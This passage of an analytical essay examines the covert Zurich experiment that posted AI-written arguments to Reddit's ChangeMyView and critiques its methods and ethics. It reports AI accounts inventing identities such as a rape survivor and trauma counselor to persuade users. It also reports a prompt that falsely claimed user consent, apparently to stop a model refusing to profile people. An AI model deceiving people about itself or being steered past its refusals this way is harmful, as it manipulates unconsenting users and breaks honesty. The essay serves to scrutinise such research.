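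Many comments in those discussions may have been invisible to other users. Ho reports in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* that the researchers said they started with 34 accounts, but that Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks, which hid their comments from everyone else. A hidden comment can't win a delta, so leaving it out would be reasonable. But the draft doesn't mention the shadow bans, so this is only a plausible explanation.

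### An unfair comparison with people

The researchers randomized which kind of AI comment a post received, but not whether it received comments from AI or from people. People choose which discussions to join, and they may arrive late or write a single sentence, while the AI comments in the archive had a median length of 226 words. The researchers reported that the AI's advantage remained after they accounted for how quickly it replied, but they did not report a similar check for length or effort.

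The AI also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. If opinions about current politics are harder to change than opinions about, say, teachers' pay, the AI had an easier set of posts.

A fairer test would have randomly assigned some posts to skilled human writers. Hackenburg and colleagues did something similar with consenting participants.

The researchers could also have left some posts without an AI comment as a control group, which would have required no extra deception. An AI comment may sometimes win a delta that a human comment would otherwise have won. If a post attracts 20 human comments, each with a 2.7 percent chance of a delta, the poster would award about half a delta on average without any AI. Comparing the share of posters who awarded any delta with and without an AI comment would have shown whether the AI changed additional minds.

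The comparisons among the three AI conditions are more reliable, because the researchers assigned those conditions at random. Personalized replies beat generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −7 to 10 points, so searching people's posting histories brought no detectable benefit. Personalization also added very little in the 19-model study, whose participants had consented.

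### The best of 16 replies, and what a delta means

The success rates measure the whole process of writing 16 replies and choosing one, so a single AI reply would probably do worse. In an extreme case, each reply has an independent 1.1 percent chance of success, and the judge always picks a successful reply if there is one. The process would then succeed about 16 percent of the time (1 − 0.989¹⁶), even though each reply is less persuasive than the average human comment.

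No real judge is that good, and replies to the same stubborn poster tend to fail together, so the effect of choosing must be much smaller. The draft contains no test of single replies to show how much smaller. This hardly matters for a study of manipulation, since a manipulator can also easily generate 16 replies. But the rates don't measure how persuasive an ordinary chatbot answer is.

A delta is also a public courtesy. In an example from the draft, a poster gives one to thank a commenter for raising factors the poster had ignored. The poster may have really changed their mind, or may have been politely acknowledging a good point. The researchers did not ask posters about their opinions afterwards, so nobody knows how long any change lasted.

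### Invented lives

Some of the AI accounts claimed to be people with painful experiences. 404 Media's archive includes comments from accounts posing as a survivor of statutory rape and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators also listed accounts posing as a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter in their announcement to the forum, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025).

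Jaidka and Ahmed used an AI model to label the 1,532 comments in the archive and found that 42.9 percent included a claim to a social, professional or personal identity. They checked a sample of 100 identity labels and found no systematic errors, so the figure is probably about right. Formal credentials were uncommon, at 3.9 percent. The AI appealed much more often to personal experience, which it could not have had.

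Jaidka and Ahmed also reported that 67.2 percent of comments either claimed an identity or referred to someone else's. This broader figure is less worrying than it sounds, because a comment could be counted just for mentioning teenagers.

A researcher read every comment before it appeared to check that it was not harmful. The reviewers evidently did not consider false life stories harmful, although readers might have confided in the fake trauma counselor or changed their minds because of a made-up assault.

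The false identities also make the results harder to interpret. A human who invented a relevant life story for nearly half of his comments might win more deltas too. The experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's skill at arguing from the effect of its false claims about itself, and the archive doesn't show which condition each comment belonged to.

### Advice that the researchers could ignore

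The University of Zurich's ethics committee for the arts and social sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on political polarization. Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reports that the committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging". The committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

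The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers could not have followed the committee's last recommendation and still run the experiment in this form. But the committee's recommendations are not legally binding, and the researchers went ahead. Their draft described the study as approved by the committee.

According to the CMV Mod Team, the researchers also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorized to personalized and fine-tuned arguments, without consulting the committee again. This change was important because personalization meant guessing people's ethnicity and politics from their posting histories.

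In their instructions to the model that did the guessing, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes the instructions. They were probably meant to keep the model from refusing.

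It is unclear who was responsible for supervising the work. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, so the researchers were responsible. But the university confirmed that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. A university could avoid this confusion by making its approval lapse when the lead researcher leaves or the plan changes substantially.

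### The researchers' defense

People who run manipulation campaigns don't ask for consent. The researchers argued that studies of consenting volunteers can't show how users behave when they don't know anyone is trying to persuade them. If AI accounts can already sway a forum unnoticed, its members are at risk whether or not anyone studies the problem, and platforms need evidence to build defenses.

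The researchers also chose a forum where people ask for arguments against their own opinions. They told Reddit users that the AI accounts wrote only 10 to 15 comments a day, compared with about 7,000 on the whole forum. In a Reddit comment recorded by the AI Incident Database, they added that none of the AI comments advocated harmful positions.

Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told the podcast Community Signal that once the experiment was over, the researchers answered questions readily and shared their ethics documents. He thought they had meant well, but said most of his fellow moderators disagreed.

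This is a serious defense of studying covert persuasion, but a weaker defense of this experiment. The posters had asked for arguments from people, in a forum that banned undisclosed AI. The researchers could also have forbidden the AI to claim a personal history, which would have removed the worst deception without revealing the experiment. The small number of comments limited the harm to individuals but not the damage to trust in the forum. MacGregor argued that research ethics gives too little weight to this kind of harm to a community.

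The draft also gives weak evidence that nobody noticed the AI. It states that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. But MacGregor had identified one account as a bot before he became a moderator. He suspected a foreign influence campaign and did not report the account. Other users may have kept quiet because of the forum's Rule 3. When the moderators announced the experiment, they had to reassure members that this rule did not prevent them from discussing the fake accounts.

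### OpenAI's test without posting

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. OpenAI's models wrote replies to existing posts, and human raters compared them with replies that people had written, without any AI comments being posted to the forum.

This design has a better human baseline than the Zurich experiment because the AI and the people answer the same posts. But it measures how persuasive an argument seems to raters, not whether it changes the original poster's mind. The offline test also can't show whether users would notice an AI account. The Zurich researchers could have used it to see which of their three conditions looked most promising, and perhaps to learn that personalization wasn't worth testing on real people.

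The moderators might have helped with a different study. One told Retraction Watch, for its article *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that they were happy to assist researchers, especially those who asked first. They said they would have refused this experiment, but a likely refusal is a poor reason not to ask.

### Complaints, an apology and an unpublished paper

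The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025. The moderators complained to the university and asked for an apology, stricter oversight and a promise not to publish. The ethics committee replied that it had no power to stop publication, that the risks were minimal, and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance.

On 26 April the moderators told the forum about the experiment. Two days later Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, called it "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit also banned the accounts used in the experiment. It does not appear to have said publicly how the demands ended.

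The researchers first defended their work, then apologized. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, they promised not to publish the results and permanently stopped using the data. The university announced that its committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand. MacGregor still wanted to know whether the researchers would delete the data and whether anyone would notify all the users who had talked to the bots.

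The moderators wanted the paper withheld to discourage other researchers from using the forum as a testing ground. This is a reasonable deterrent, since researchers value publications. But copies of the draft, which claims that AI was up to six times as persuasive as people, still circulate. A full paper might have shown how many deltas came from deleted posts and how the human rate was calculated. The researchers could still release a table of totals for each condition, including the deleted posts, without being rewarded with a journal article.

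### A milder experiment with awards

A few weeks after the ChangeMyView experiment ended, another team began testing social influence on Reddit users without their informed consent. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users awards, which appear as badges on their posts or comments. Each award cost about $1 and came with a short message from an account that looked like either a person or an obvious bot. The message praised the recipient's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery.

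| | ChangeMyView experiment | Awards experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | An AI-written argument against the person's opinion | A badge and a message of up to 100 characters |
| Subjects | Included rape, race and politics | Researchers screened out sensitive subjects |
| Deception | Invented identities and life stories | Automated accounts posing as human; praise unrelated to the post |
| Profiling | Guesses about ethnicity and politics | None; researchers tracked activity before and after the award |
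| Review | Researchers did not follow the committee's advice | The London School of Economics approved the design |
| Debriefing | Researchers told the moderators afterwards | One public post, planned for when the study is published |

The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments, divided among eight kinds of award and a control group that got nothing. None of the awards made people contribute more over the next 12 hours. People who won a bot's lottery made fewer contributions than the control group (P = 0.027) and wrote fewer words in total (P = 0.009).

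Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of tests but reported uncorrected results. They compared eight kinds of award with the control group, so a standard correction would require a P below about 0.006 for the strongest result on each measure. The apparent harm from lottery awards may therefore be due to chance. The researchers also found that recipients were more likely to reply privately to a "human" account than to a bot.

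These results don't contradict the ChangeMyView experiment. The award messages were fixed sentences that contained no arguments, so they reveal little about what a language model can do in a discussion.

Oda and colleagues openly acknowledged the lack of consent and the mild deception, and decided that collecting more data would be hard to justify because the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone. Their plan to debrief recipients through a single public post is less convincing, because most recipients will probably never see it. They considered private messages unviable because recipients were unlikely to remember the award. But the software had already sent every recipient a message, and people who have forgotten an experiment may still want to know about it.

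### What the secrecy bought

By working in secret, the Zurich researchers reached people who held their opinions sincerely, had come to the forum for their own reasons, and did not know that AI accounts were trying to persuade them. A study with participants' consent can provide the first two conditions. Researchers could invite regular posters to a forum where some commenters are AI, ask them to post opinions they really hold, and randomly assign each post an extra reply from an AI, one from a person, or none. Months later, they could ask the posters about those opinions again. This study would include the human baseline, control group and follow-up that the covert experiment lacked.

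Volunteers in such a study would know that any commenter might be AI, and only a covert design avoids this. But the Zurich researchers did not measure how much this knowledge matters, because none of their accounts disclosed being AI. Labeling a random half of the accounts would have shown whether secrecy made the AI more persuasive, which was the main reason they gave for not asking for consent.

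The experiment also unintentionally tested Reddit's defenses. Reddit caught 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks, while the other 13 kept posting for months. A study of consenting volunteers could not have shown this. But the test only had to be hidden from the staff and software that detect fake accounts. Reddit's management could have authorized it, just as companies hire people to break into their computer systems, and could have limited the accounts to harmless comments without invented life stories.

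The company in the ballot-measure example would gain little from this kind of secrecy. Its users already know they are talking to an AI, so the company would learn nothing about its assistant by having it pose as a voter.
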